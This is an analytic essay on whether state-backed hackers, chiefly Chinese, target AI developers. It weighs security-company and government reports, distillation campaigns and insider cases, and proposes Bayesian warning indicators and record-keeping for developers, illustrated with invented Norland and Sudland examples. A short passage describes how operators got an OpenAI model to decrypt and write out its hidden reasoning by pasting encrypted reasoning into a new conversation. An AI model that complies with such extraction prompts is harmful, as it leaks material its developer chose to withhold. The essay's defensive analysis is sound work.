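The *2026 Technology Threat Landscape Report*, published on 9 June by the American security company CrowdStrike (2026), covers April 2025 to March 2026. Chinese groups accounted for more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions at technology companies, and one North Korean group, Famous Chollima, accounted for 47% of state-sponsored "interactive intrusions".

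The two figures add up to 105%, so they can't be shares of the same total. The first is a share of targeted intrusions, and the second is a share of hands-on operations, in which a person works inside the victim's network instead of leaving the work to malware. Suppose that states carried out 100 intrusions at technology companies, that Chinese groups were behind 58 of the 100, and that 40 of the 100 were hands-on. Both figures would be right if Famous Chollima carried out 19 of those 40, which is about 47% of the hands-on operations but only 19% of all the intrusions. The Chinese groups would then have carried out at most 21 of the hands-on operations and at least 37 of the other 60 intrusions.

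CrowdStrike also attributes 65% of all hands-on operations against the sector to criminals. Even if states carried out all the rest, Famous Chollima would account for about 16% of the total and all other state-backed groups together for about 19%. CrowdStrike's announcement gives percentages without the underlying counts, so the 58% may be a large share of a small number of intrusions.

None of these figures is about AI developers. A "technology company" might train AI models, host email or sell accounting software. In the invented example, if one technology company in a hundred were an AI developer and the Chinese groups chose their targets without regard to AI, there would be a 56% chance that none of their 58 intrusions hit an AI developer.

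### "Steals" and "likely"

In a press release headed "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build", CrowdStrike described Chinese groups as escalating their espionage to steal AI capabilities and intellectual property. CrowdStrike (2026) was more careful in a blog post about the same report, writing that the groups' operations "appear to be driven by" an interest in technology and intellectual property, and that AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target".

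The blog post also gives the reasoning behind "likely". China wants to be self-sufficient in key technologies, so its hackers probably want AI. This argument rests on Chinese policy and does not depend on any hacking CrowdStrike observed. Neither text names an AI developer as a victim or describes the theft of a model.

The blog's three examples of Chinese activity mostly suggest other aims. Sunrise Panda targeted technology companies in East and Southeast Asia, particularly their mail systems, and seems to have seen them as a possible route to government communications. Murky Panda tried common passwords at more than 340 organisations in many sectors, so an attempt on any one of them is weak evidence of interest in that organisation. Warp Panda repeatedly broke into North American technology companies and stayed, but CrowdStrike doesn't say what it was looking for. The press release mentions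 Murky Panda's 340 victims under a heading about Beijing's AI ambitions but omits that they came from many sectors.

The two texts also differ on whether technology's top ranking is new. The press release describes technology as "now" the most targeted industry in the world because of AI, but according to the blog, it has been the most targeted for several years. If the blog is right, the ranking can't show that AI has recently become a priority.

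Later accounts vary in how much of the caution they keep. eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026) retains the phrase "appears driven by". Softprom's *CrowdStrike 2026 Technology Threat Report* (2026), a marketing page, describes state hackers as "systematically targeting AI research labs" and the companies that supply foundation models. It reports no additional evidence, so it shouldn't count as a second source.

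### What the Five-Year Plan adds

CrowdStrike's reasoning would also apply to China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030), which PolySwarm used to forecast attacks on AI and many other fields. The plan is good evidence that China wants to be strong in AI, but it is too broad to explain any particular intrusion.

The phishing of May 2024 came well before the plan, as did nine of the twelve months covered by CrowdStrike's report, so the timing gives little reason to think the plan caused the hacking. The previous plan also covered AI, so a match between the plan and the targets fits a standing interest better than a new requirement.

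It is more useful to look at which organisations hackers choose when they could have chosen others. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a campaign against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks linked the campaign to China with moderate confidence. Seven of the targets were in the supply chain for chips and advanced manufacturing, four worked on human rights or civil society, and three were in defence or defence policy. AI developers weren't one of the main groups, although automated tools had made it easy to add targets.

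Before attacking a supplier of chip-making equipment, the hackers had obtained its remote-access addresses and shared passwords. This suggests a definite interest in chips, which AI developers need in large numbers. But one person or a small team probably ran the whole campaign, so the list of targets may reflect only one assignment, and AI developers could have been assigned to someone else.

### Google's reports of February and September 2026

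Google both develops AI models and tracks state hackers. In February 2026 Google wrote that it had not observed advanced persistent threats, the industry's term for skilled and usually state-backed hacking groups, directly attacking frontier models or generative AI products. It had seen frequent attempts to copy its models, but these came from private companies around the world and from researchers.

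Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September, gave a different picture. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026) reports that groups ranging from state spies to extortion gangs increasingly targeted proprietary AI research and models between April and June, and that the targeting "went beyond AI labs". This implies that some labs were targeted, but doesn't show whether spies or extortionists attacked them.

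Google's September report is consistent with its February one, which covered attacks on models and AI products. The September finding also covers research files at any organisation that works with AI. State hackers may have begun a new kind of targeting in the spring, or Google may have widened what it was looking for. Figures for both periods that used the same definition would help to settle this.

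The most relevant group in the September report is UNC6508, which Google links to China. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it targeted proprietary AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America. This is better evidence of a Chinese requirement on AI than CrowdStrike's percentages because it concerns what the hackers were trying to get. But a hospital's AI research is also medical research, and a military laboratory would interest Chinese spies even if it had no AI.

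Hackers may also want the computers that AI runs on. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google suspects the same group of running AI models inside cloud systems it had already broken into, using the victims' computing power and making itself harder for outsiders to monitor. AI developers have a lot of computing power, so a break-in at one wouldn't by itself show that the hackers were after its models.

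### Stolen models and ransom notes

Criminals have stolen AI models. ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* (2026) describes two of Google's cases. In one, intruders took AI research data, proprietary AI models and information on drug research from a healthcare organisation, and threatened to publish everything unless it paid. In the other, they took source code, prompts and model scripts from a company that generates media with AI, also for extortion. If these victims had reported only the theft of their models, many readers would probably have suspected a foreign government.

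Suppliers are exposed too. *AISN #71*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that hackers stole private data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, and then auctioned it. The auction suggests the motive was money. Google linked another large attack in the same wave to North Korea, and readers could easily mistake this for an attribution of the Mercor theft. A state could still have bought the data at auction and learned how two leading developers train their models without hacking anyone.

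### Copying a model by asking it questions

The most detailed accusations against Chinese organisations concern distillation, in which a company sends a large number of questions to another company's model, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The company doesn't get the original model's weights, so its own model may be better or worse than the original on any given task. AI companies routinely distil their own models, but American developers' terms of use forbid competitors from distilling theirs.

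In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of asking Claude millions of questions through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Infosecurity Magazine. ITmedia reports that one campaign against Google's models used more than 100 million prompts. The White House issued a memo on the practice in April.

OpenAI described an attempt to copy its models' hidden reasoning as well as their answers. The models produce this reasoning before they reply, and it is valuable for training. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China's Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning* explains one method, used in a campaign that began on 1 July. The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to decrypt it and write it out. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with the Chinese company Moonshot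 AI, but couldn't tell whether all the operators were working together. The operators did not break the encryption itself, get into a database or read other users' stored conversations. In a targeting record, this isn't graded as a compromise of OpenAI's network, although the operators did get reasoning that OpenAI had tried to hide.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly got around bans on Chinese users by sending requests through resellers known as "transfer stations".

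In the advisory, the agencies write that DeepSeek copied a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have merged several periods. Either way, the list doesn't show how soon DeepSeek began copying any particular model.

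The agencies judge that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than that the government ordered the copying. An AI company has good reason to copy a better rival, and Google saw private companies around the world trying to do so but did not suggest that their governments had asked them to. The copying would probably look similar whether or not Beijing had an intelligence requirement on American models, so its likelihood ratio as evidence of such a requirement is close to 1.

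Distillation may still affect what the state asks its hackers to do. If Chinese companies can learn enough by querying models, the government has less reason to send hackers after the same capabilities. It would still have reason to target what distillation can't supply, such as the weights themselves, training methods and unreleased models.

Cases in which hackers use a model to attack someone else belong in a separate record from attacks on AI developers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people tried to use Claude for hacking, fraud, surveillance and other harmful purposes. If a state hacker asks Claude for help with a phishing email, the target is whoever receives the email, not Anthropic.

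### Insiders and false employees

An employee of an AI developer may not need to hack anything to steal its secrets. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In 2022 and 2023, while preparing to run his own AI company in China, he had copied confidential files to a personal account. The files described the chips and software used to train models in Google's AI data centres, and the case didn't concern model weights.

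To convict someone of economic espionage, American prosecutors must prove that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls, but not that the government asked for it. Ding had applied to a Shanghai talent programme, which is evidence that he expected the Chinese authorities to value his knowledge. He resembles a contractor who guesses what the state will want, except that he seems to have planned to use the files in his own business. His case shows that AI developers' secrets have a market in China, but it is weak evidence that the state ordered anyone to collect them.

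North Korea organises job fraud mainly for the wages, which help to pay for its weapons programmes. CrowdStrike describes how the North Korean group Famous Chollima used AI to improve its false identities and used American front companies to get remote IT jobs at technology firms. The group carried out almost half of the state-sponsored hands-on operations in CrowdStrike's report, but the company says the group's main aim was money.

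An AI developer that unknowingly hired one of these workers would still have a serious problem, since a worker who took the job to earn a salary could later be ordered to copy source code. This would be the quickest kind of retasking, because the worker would already have access. But the choice of employer is weak evidence of what North Korea wants to know. Technology companies pay well and often allow remote work, which explains the pattern without any intelligence requirement on AI.

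### What nobody has shown

China very probably has a collection requirement that covers American AI. Its leaders have openly made AI a national goal, so an analyst would have assumed this already, and the hacking evidence adds only a little. TA419's targeting is the best evidence of an interest in AI policy, and UNC6508's is the best evidence of an interest in AI research. The best evidence of an interest in the developers themselves is still one failed phishing campaign from 2024 with an uncertain link to the Chinese state. There is much less evidence about other countries. North Korea's activity at technology companies looks mostly financially motivated, and Russian hackers appear in the record mainly as users of AI.

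As of early December 2026, no government, developer or security company appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a leading AI model. No one has published an order to hack an AI developer either. The closest case in the indictments of Chinese hackers is Li Xiaoyu's 2020 intrusion into a British AI and cancer research firm, and prosecutors list no theft from it.

The developers' defences are a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from this silence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times story from December, reports that security reviews placed both companies at or just below level three on a five-level scale designed by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Level three is meant to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, while the top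 two levels are meant to stop the most capable states. The ratings show that a state could probably get in, but not that one has tried. They also make an undetected intrusion more plausible.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has stolen a leading model's weights, and a 20% chance that the public would have heard by now if it had. The absence of any confirmed case should lower her estimate of theft only to about 26%. If she put the chance of publicity at 50%, her estimate would fall to about 18%. The 20% figure seems more realistic, because a developer might not detect the theft, might not want to disclose it while preparing to sell shares, or might keep quiet because investigators asked it to. Xu's alleged theft of pandemic research stayed secret for more than five years. With the same delay, a theft of model weights in the summer of 2024 wouldn't become public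 until late 2029.

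## Signals that would show AI developers had become a priority target

The public might not hear of a stolen model until five years after the theft, so developers and governments need earlier evidence that a state has begun to concentrate on AI companies. One more phishing email wouldn't be enough, because China very probably collects intelligence on American AI already, and its hackers would send such emails whether AI developers were a top priority or a middling one.

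"Priority target" is too vague to test. In August 1969, American analysts had to judge whether the Soviet Union would attack China's young nuclear programme. Fisk, in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, states the question as two hypotheses that anyone could check a month later: the Soviets would try within that month, or they wouldn't. For AI developers, a comparable hypothesis is that this year the state has at least one hacking unit working mainly on the leading developers. The alternative is that AI developers are on a long list of technology companies that its hackers attack when they get the chance. Outsiders couldn't check this within a month, but a leak or an indictment might settle it years later.

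### Borrowing from military warning

Intelligence agencies have long listed signs to watch for. Cynthia Grabo, in *Warning Intelligence* (1987), traces the American lists to the late 1940s, when the Berlin blockade and other threats led officials to write down what a foreign country might do before starting a war. Each item on the list is called an indicator, and evidence that it is happening is called an indication. Analysts who write the list in advance can't choose the signs to fit what they have already seen.

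No single sign is likely to settle whether AI developers have become a priority target. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes a meeting of military officers who tried to agree on an unmistakable sign of a coming war. After arguing for more than 90 minutes, they were no closer to agreement and probably further apart.

An analyst can weigh each sign by its likelihood ratio, as in the battery example. Zlotnick, who tested this method as a CIA analyst, explains in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* why alarming evidence can be nearly useless. If a big country has spent months threatening a small neighbour, troops at the border are almost as likely if it is bluffing as if it plans to invade, so the ratio is about 1. Phishing against AI developers is similarly weak evidence that they have become a priority once an analyst accepts that the state has an ordinary interest in them.

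McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, recommends signal detection theory as another way to judge analysts' accuracy. The theory separates hits, when an alarm sounds and the danger is real, from false alarms. A sign's likelihood ratio is its hit rate divided by its false-alarm rate. Suppose hackers phish a developer's staff in 90% of the years in which the state has a dedicated unit and in 75% of the years in which it doesn't. The likelihood ratio for phishing is then 1.2. If they use a previously unknown software flaw against AI developers and no one else in 12% of the years with a unit and 2% of those without, the ratio for that sign is 6.

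On the same figures, the signs rank differently when they are absent. A year without any phishing would multiply the odds of a dedicated unit by 0.4 (10% divided by 25%), while a year without an unknown flaw would multiply them by 0.9. So although an unknown flaw is much stronger evidence for a dedicated unit than phishing is, its absence is only weak evidence against one.

### Nine signals and what they are worth

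The weights in this table are guesses, because nobody has measured them. Each weight is how many times more likely the signal is if the state has a dedicated unit than if it has only an ordinary interest. The delay is the time from the hostile act to the first public report.

| Signal | Innocent or rival explanation | Who could see it | Likely delay | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing of a developer's staff | Routine spying or crime | The developer and its email provider | Weeks to months | 1.2 |
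| An attack just after a model release or a new export control | Coincidence, since such events are frequent | The developer | Months | 1.3 |
| A group drops its former targets | It changed its tools, or observers lost sight of it | Security companies with years of data on the group | Six months to two years | 2 |
| Return after eviction | Habit, or an old password that still works | The developer | Months to years | 3 |
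| Searches for weights, training code or researchers' mail | Extortion, or theft for a rival company | The developer, if it logs what intruders open | One to five years | 4 |
| Spread to one developer's suppliers, cloud hosts, evaluators and staff's personal accounts | Interest in the suppliers' other customers | Nobody, unless the victims compare notes | One to three years | 5 |
| An unknown flaw used only against AI developers | Other victims haven't noticed | The software's maker, governments and large security companies | Months to years | 6 |
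| A leaked contract or price list that names AI developers | Forgery, or a contractor's hopeful sales pitch | Anyone, once it leaks | Unpredictable, often years | 7 |
| Several services of one state pursue the same developers separately | One crew under several names | Governments, and occasionally a security company | Several years | 8 |

The signals near the bottom are the most informative but generally take the longest to become public. An analyst can't multiply the weights of several signals from one intrusion as if they were independent. For example, if a group searches for training code and comes back after eviction, a single order may explain both signals.

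### What the state is willing to spend

If two intelligence services independently break into the same AI developer, each has probably decided, or heard from a customer, that the company is worth the effort. Shared tools can make it hard to establish that there really are two services, as they did with the groups attacking Taiwan's chip industry. The best evidence would be two crews inside a developer's network at the same time, using different servers and copying the same files, apparently unaware of each other. Finding only one service is weak evidence that the developer is a low priority, because a well-organised government might give the job to a single unit so that its hackers don't get in one another's way.

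Persistent groups often return after being evicted, so a return alone is weak evidence that a developer is a priority. Li Xiaoyu, for example, went back to at least one victim apparently just to see whether his hidden access still worked. A return by a new route is stronger evidence because it takes new work. If a developer removes hackers and they come back a week later through a supplier, somebody probably still wants the data badly.

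A flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about is valuable because no fix exists. Each use gives defenders a chance to find it, so hackers have a reason to save it for targets that matter. But an intelligence officer allegedly gave Li such a flaw to use against a Burmese human rights group, which is very unlikely to have been one of Beijing's highest priorities. The weight of 6 therefore applies only if hackers used the flaw solely on AI developers, which the software's maker may be able to check. Several such flaws in one year, all used against the same few companies, would deserve a much higher weight.

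The cost of an attack may become a poorer guide to a state's priorities. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for protecting American AI, argues that AI models will increasingly help attackers who have fewer resources. If a model can find software flaws cheaply, hackers will have less reason to save them for important targets, and analysts will have to give less weight to their use.

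If a group abandoned its former targets to pursue AI developers, that would be a signal, because the state would be giving up intelligence it used to collect. But it takes two or three quarters without detected activity to establish that a group has stopped, and a decline can have causes other than retasking, as the drop in Chinese break-ins after 2014 may have. The signal would be stronger if the sensors that used to detect the group at shipping companies were still running and no longer detected it there, but could still detect it at AI developers.

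### What the hackers look for, and through whom

Intruders who ignore payroll and customer records and go straight to training code clearly want the code, but that doesn't show who they work for. Criminals have already stolen AI models for extortion, and a rival company would search for much the same files as a spy. A ransom note would point to crime, but the lack of one wouldn't rule it out, because thieves can also sell to a private buyer. If the hackers search researchers' email for the name of a specific unreleased model or for discussions of a failed training run, their customer probably knows a good deal about AI.

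A state's hackers may target people and companies connected to an AI developer before they target the developer itself. *Combating Surprise Introducing the Kinetic Predictive Analytic Technique* (2022), an article published by the CIA, proposes working out the steps that have to happen before an event and then looking for them. To steal a model's weights, hackers would have to find out who has access to them, break into one of those people's accounts or machines, and move a very large file without anyone stopping them. They might begin with an engineer's private email, a cloud host's support staff or an outside evaluator who tests models before release.

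RBC-Ukraine's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic*, a report on the phishing of AI policy experts in 2026, cites security specialists who say that Chinese hackers already attack every level of the AI industry, from chip makers to leading scientists. Attacks spread across the industry could therefore reflect ordinary interest. It would be more worrying if, within a month, hackers targeted one developer's cloud host, the evaluators of its next model and the private accounts of three of its engineers, because these victims would have little in common except their connection to the developer.

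A cloud host that serves an AI developer has many other customers, and a spy may be after one of them. The intruder may also be preparing for sabotage. According to Infosecurity Magazine, many experts believe that China is placing hackers in critical infrastructure so that it could disrupt services during a war. A large data centre might be a useful target for such disruption even if its owner had never trained an AI model.

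### Dates and documents

An attack shortly after a model release is weak evidence of deliberate timing, because AI companies and governments make so many announcements that an attack will often follow one by chance. If there are 40 notable releases and export-control announcements in a year, an attack on a random day has a 54% chance of falling within a week after at least one of them. If 70% of a dedicated unit's attacks fell within those weeks, that timing would be only 1.3 times as likely for the unit's attacks as for attacks on random days.

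A narrower pattern, such as attacks that repeatedly start just after a model release, is much harder to dismiss as chance. If a developer releases eight models a year, a randomly timed attack has about a 4% chance of starting within two days after a release, and the chance that three out of three would do so is less than 1 in 10,000. The developer would still have to check whether its staff watch the systems more closely in release weeks and miss attacks in other weeks.

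Export controls need different treatment because they may cause a change in priorities instead of resulting from one. Zlotnick gives the example of President Kennedy's warnings in 1962 against putting Soviet missiles in Cuba, which Kennedy hoped would stop the shipments. An analyst who applied the formula mechanically would instead raise the odds that missiles were on their way, because Kennedy was more likely to give such warnings if they were. Zlotnick's remedy is to imagine even odds before the event and estimate directly what they should be after it. An analyst could do the same with a new ban on chip sales, which might push a government to steal what it can no longer buy or to spend the money on its own chip industry.

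Documents can be both the clearest evidence and the easiest to fake. Suppose a genuine price list naming AI developers would leak in 10% of years if the state had a dedicated unit and in 0.5% if it didn't, a ratio of 20. If there is also a 1% chance each year that somebody forges such a list, whether or not the unit exists, the chances of a list appearing become about 11% and 1.5%, and the ratio falls to about 7. Even a genuine list might not reflect what the state wants, since i-Soon tried to sell access that nobody had ordered. A high price for a developer's inbox might only mean that it is hard to get into.

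Analysts can also reject a document too quickly. Zlotnick notes that an analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never be foolish enough to send missiles to Cuba would have struggled to believe refugees who said they had seen the missiles. Similarly, an analyst who thinks a state gets all it needs by querying American models would be inclined to call the price list a forgery.

### Why there is no useful starting date

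Analysts could measure retasking speed from the date of the outbreak in Wuhan. AI has no comparable starting date, because interest in it has grown over years through new models, chip restrictions and national plans. Any trigger an analyst picked would be arbitrary, so the lag counted from it wouldn't measure how quickly a state retasked its hackers.

Grabo writes that most crises have deep roots and that early signs often appear months or years beforehand. She therefore wanted some analysts to examine evidence in depth instead of keeping up with each day's reports. Analysts can apply this to AI developers by comparing the state's effort against them this year with its effort last year.

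In the invented example, Norland's hackers first email a Sudland AI developer in 2023. They spend ten days inside developers' networks in 2024, 15 in 2025 and 200 in 2026, when they also use two previously unknown flaws and return twice after being evicted. The change in 2026 would justify a warning, but an analyst could miss it by treating Norland's interest in AI as something already known.

Evidence of effort also goes out of date. Zlotnick points out that a hypothesis about a government's current policy isn't quite the same in February as in January, because governments reconsider. So the phishing campaign of May 2024 is weaker evidence about what China's hackers were doing in late 2026 than about what they were doing in the summer of 2024.

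### Password guessing at 300 companies

Suppose Norland's hackers try common passwords at 300 Sudland companies in one week, and two of the companies develop AI. A newspaper reports that Norland is attacking the AI industry. An analyst who had estimated a 10% chance that Norland has a unit dedicated to AI developers wants to know how far to raise that estimate.

She estimates that the hackers might have tried 10,000 companies, of which 50 develop AI. If they chose at random, there would be a 26% chance that exactly two of the 300 companies on the list were AI developers. If a new priority had doubled each developer's chance of appearing on the list, that figure would be 23%. The second figure is about 0.9 times the first, so her estimate of the probability of a new priority should fall slightly, to 9%.

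If six of the 300 companies had been AI developers, the ratio would be about 16 and her estimate would rise to 64%. She can work this out only because she knows how many companies the hackers tried. If the two AI developers had announced the attacks and the other 298 companies had said nothing, she might have thought the hackers were interested only in AI.

### Three intrusions at one training team

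In the second invented case, hackers break into the accounts of one team at a Sudland developer three times in six months. The team trains the company's largest model. The hackers get in first through an engineer's private email, then through the company that maintains the team's computers, and finally through an unknown flaw. Each time they look for training code, and the technical evidence connects all three intrusions to Norland.

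The analyst again starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. She thinks a single intrusion of this kind is five times likelier if Norland has a dedicated unit. The value of the other two depends on how separate they really were:

| What connects the intrusions | Combined ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing except the target and the state | 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 | 125 to 9 | 93% |
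| Separate crews that all read the same announcement about the team's work | 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 | 45 to 9 | 83% |
| One crew that changed its servers and tools | 5 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 9 | 9 to 9 | 50% |

Even in the last row, her estimate is far above the 9% in the password case. But if she counted the AI developers attacked, she would get two for the password guessing and only one for the training team.

She should spend her time finding out whether the crews were separate, since the answer could move her estimate by more than 40 percentage points. She should also check whether the team does other work that Norland might want. If it also trains a model for Sudland's navy, the three intrusions may have been aimed at the naval work.

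Psychology gives some support for scoring each piece of evidence separately. Zlotnick cites findings that people seem to judge single items better than they combine many. *Theorem for Prediction*, another CIA article, describes an experiment in which college students drew poker chips and gave new odds after each draw, which researchers compared with the odds from Bayes' formula. Real intelligence problems are less tidy. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, which describes the CIA's attempts to use the method on such problems, states many reservations and reports that its Middle East study was less satisfying than the other two.

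### What a quiet year is worth

Suppose each campaign against AI developers has a 20% chance of becoming public within a year, independent of the others. The chance that five campaigns all stay hidden is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so a year without news would be unsurprising even if a state had run five campaigns. The chance that all stay hidden drops below 5% only with 14 or more campaigns.

A year with no public reports of campaigns against AI developers is still some evidence that none took place. Suppose an analyst thinks five campaigns and no campaigns are equally likely, and that each campaign has an independent 20% chance of becoming public. A year without reports should lower her estimate of the chance of five campaigns from 50% to about 25%. But if all five used the same hidden method, or hit the same secretive developer, they might become public together or not at all. In the extreme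 case, where either all five become public or none do, the chance of no reports would be 80%, and her estimate should fall only to 44%.

The 20% yearly chance of disclosure is a guess, and the disclosure lags of 2020 ranged from weeks to more than five years. If the chance stayed at 20% every year, a single campaign would have a 33% chance of staying hidden for five years.

Signs of targeting can also fade because the hackers have already succeeded. Grabo writes that a lull in new signs shortly before an attack is not at all unusual. Hackers who have gained lasting access to a developer's network have less reason to keep phishing its staff, so a sudden fall in phishing should prompt a search of the network before anyone treats it as good news.

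### Defences that can't wait for the signals

Grabo distinguishes tactical warning, which comes when an attack is under way or about to begin, from strategic warning, which comes early enough for leaders to act on it. How early it must come depends on how long the countermeasures take. If a developer needs two years to rebuild a data centre to withstand a capable state, evidence that becomes public after three years is too late for that decision, though it may help with the next one.

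Current security guidance is based on the worst case. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) defines the top level of RAND's five-level scale as a posture that could plausibly thwart "top-priority operations" by the most capable institutions. The standard is meant for a developer that a state has already made a priority, but developers can adopt it without proof that this has happened. IFP likewise proposes a national effort to reach the top level.

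The signals can still affect which defences developers put in place first. Attempts on engineers' private accounts would be a reason to protect those accounts this month, and repeated intrusions by one group through the same supplier would be a reason to change that supplier's access.

### What developers and governments would have to record

Most of the informative signals are invisible to any one organisation. A developer can see that hackers came back after eviction, but usually not that the same hackers are also inside its cloud host or have stopped attacking shipyards. For each attempt, a developer would have to record:

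- the date of the hostile act and, separately, the date when somebody noticed it;
- the people, teams and machines the hackers went for, including any personal accounts that staff choose to report;
- how far they got, even if they failed;
- what they searched for, opened and copied;
- how they got in, and whether the software's maker already knew of the flaw;
- when the developer removed them, and when and how they returned.

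It would also need to record how many people and systems it was monitoring, and keep its logs for years so that staff could search them again after a new warning.

The suppliers, hosts and evaluators would need to keep similar records in a common format. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project to write a plan and a standard for the top security level. The project has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI laboratories, data-centre operators and chip providers, as well as national security leaders. These are roughly the people whose records an analyst would want to compare.

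The copying of American models shows why pooling information matters. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese AI companies spread their requests across several providers and platforms so that none would detect the whole operation, and switched automatically to another route when blocked. Hackers who spread their attacks across a developer, its suppliers and its employees' homes would be just as hard to recognise from any one of those places.

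Governments would have to contribute information that only they are likely to have. Intercepts or human sources may show them whether two hacking groups belong to different services, and they could share that conclusion without explaining how they reached it. They could also say whether hackers had used a flaw elsewhere, and provide counts from comparison sectors such as chip design or biotechnology.

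Grabo argues that a warning is useless unless it reaches the decision-maker and convinces him. At an AI developer, a security analyst may recognise that the company has become a priority target, but only an executive can delay a release or cut off a supplier.

### What speaks against sharing

Sharing details of intrusions can help the hackers if those details leak, because they learn which of their methods defenders can recognise and can switch to others, as APT29 did after the advisory of July 2020. A common database of intrusions at AI developers would also be a very valuable target, because a foreign service could use it to see which of its operations had gone undetected.

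Developers have commercial reasons to withhold reports of intrusions. The company that searches hardest for intrusions and reports them most honestly will seem to have the worst security, and its competitors may read the reports. Removing names wouldn't help much, because there are so few leading developers that a date and a description of the stolen files might be enough to identify the victim.

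Employees could suffer too. An engineer may reasonably not want her employer, let alone a government, to see her private email. Staff with relatives in the suspected country might be distrusted because hackers had targeted them. If reporting an odd message leads to an interrogation, people will stop reporting, and the developer will lose one of its few ways of seeing attacks on personal accounts.

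Sharing would also bring more attacks to light, so reports would rise in the first year even if the number of attacks stayed level. Analysts might have to wait for a second year of data before they could trust a trend, which would add to the delay.

A workable compromise might be to share technical details privately within days, give a small trusted body the fuller records, and publish only yearly totals. The trusted body should keep its old estimates and compare them with later leaks and indictments. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues against judging warnings simply as successes or failures, and the body's estimates would often be partly right. An analyst might correctly identify the state and the developer but expect the hackers to steal a model when they wanted the researchers' mail.
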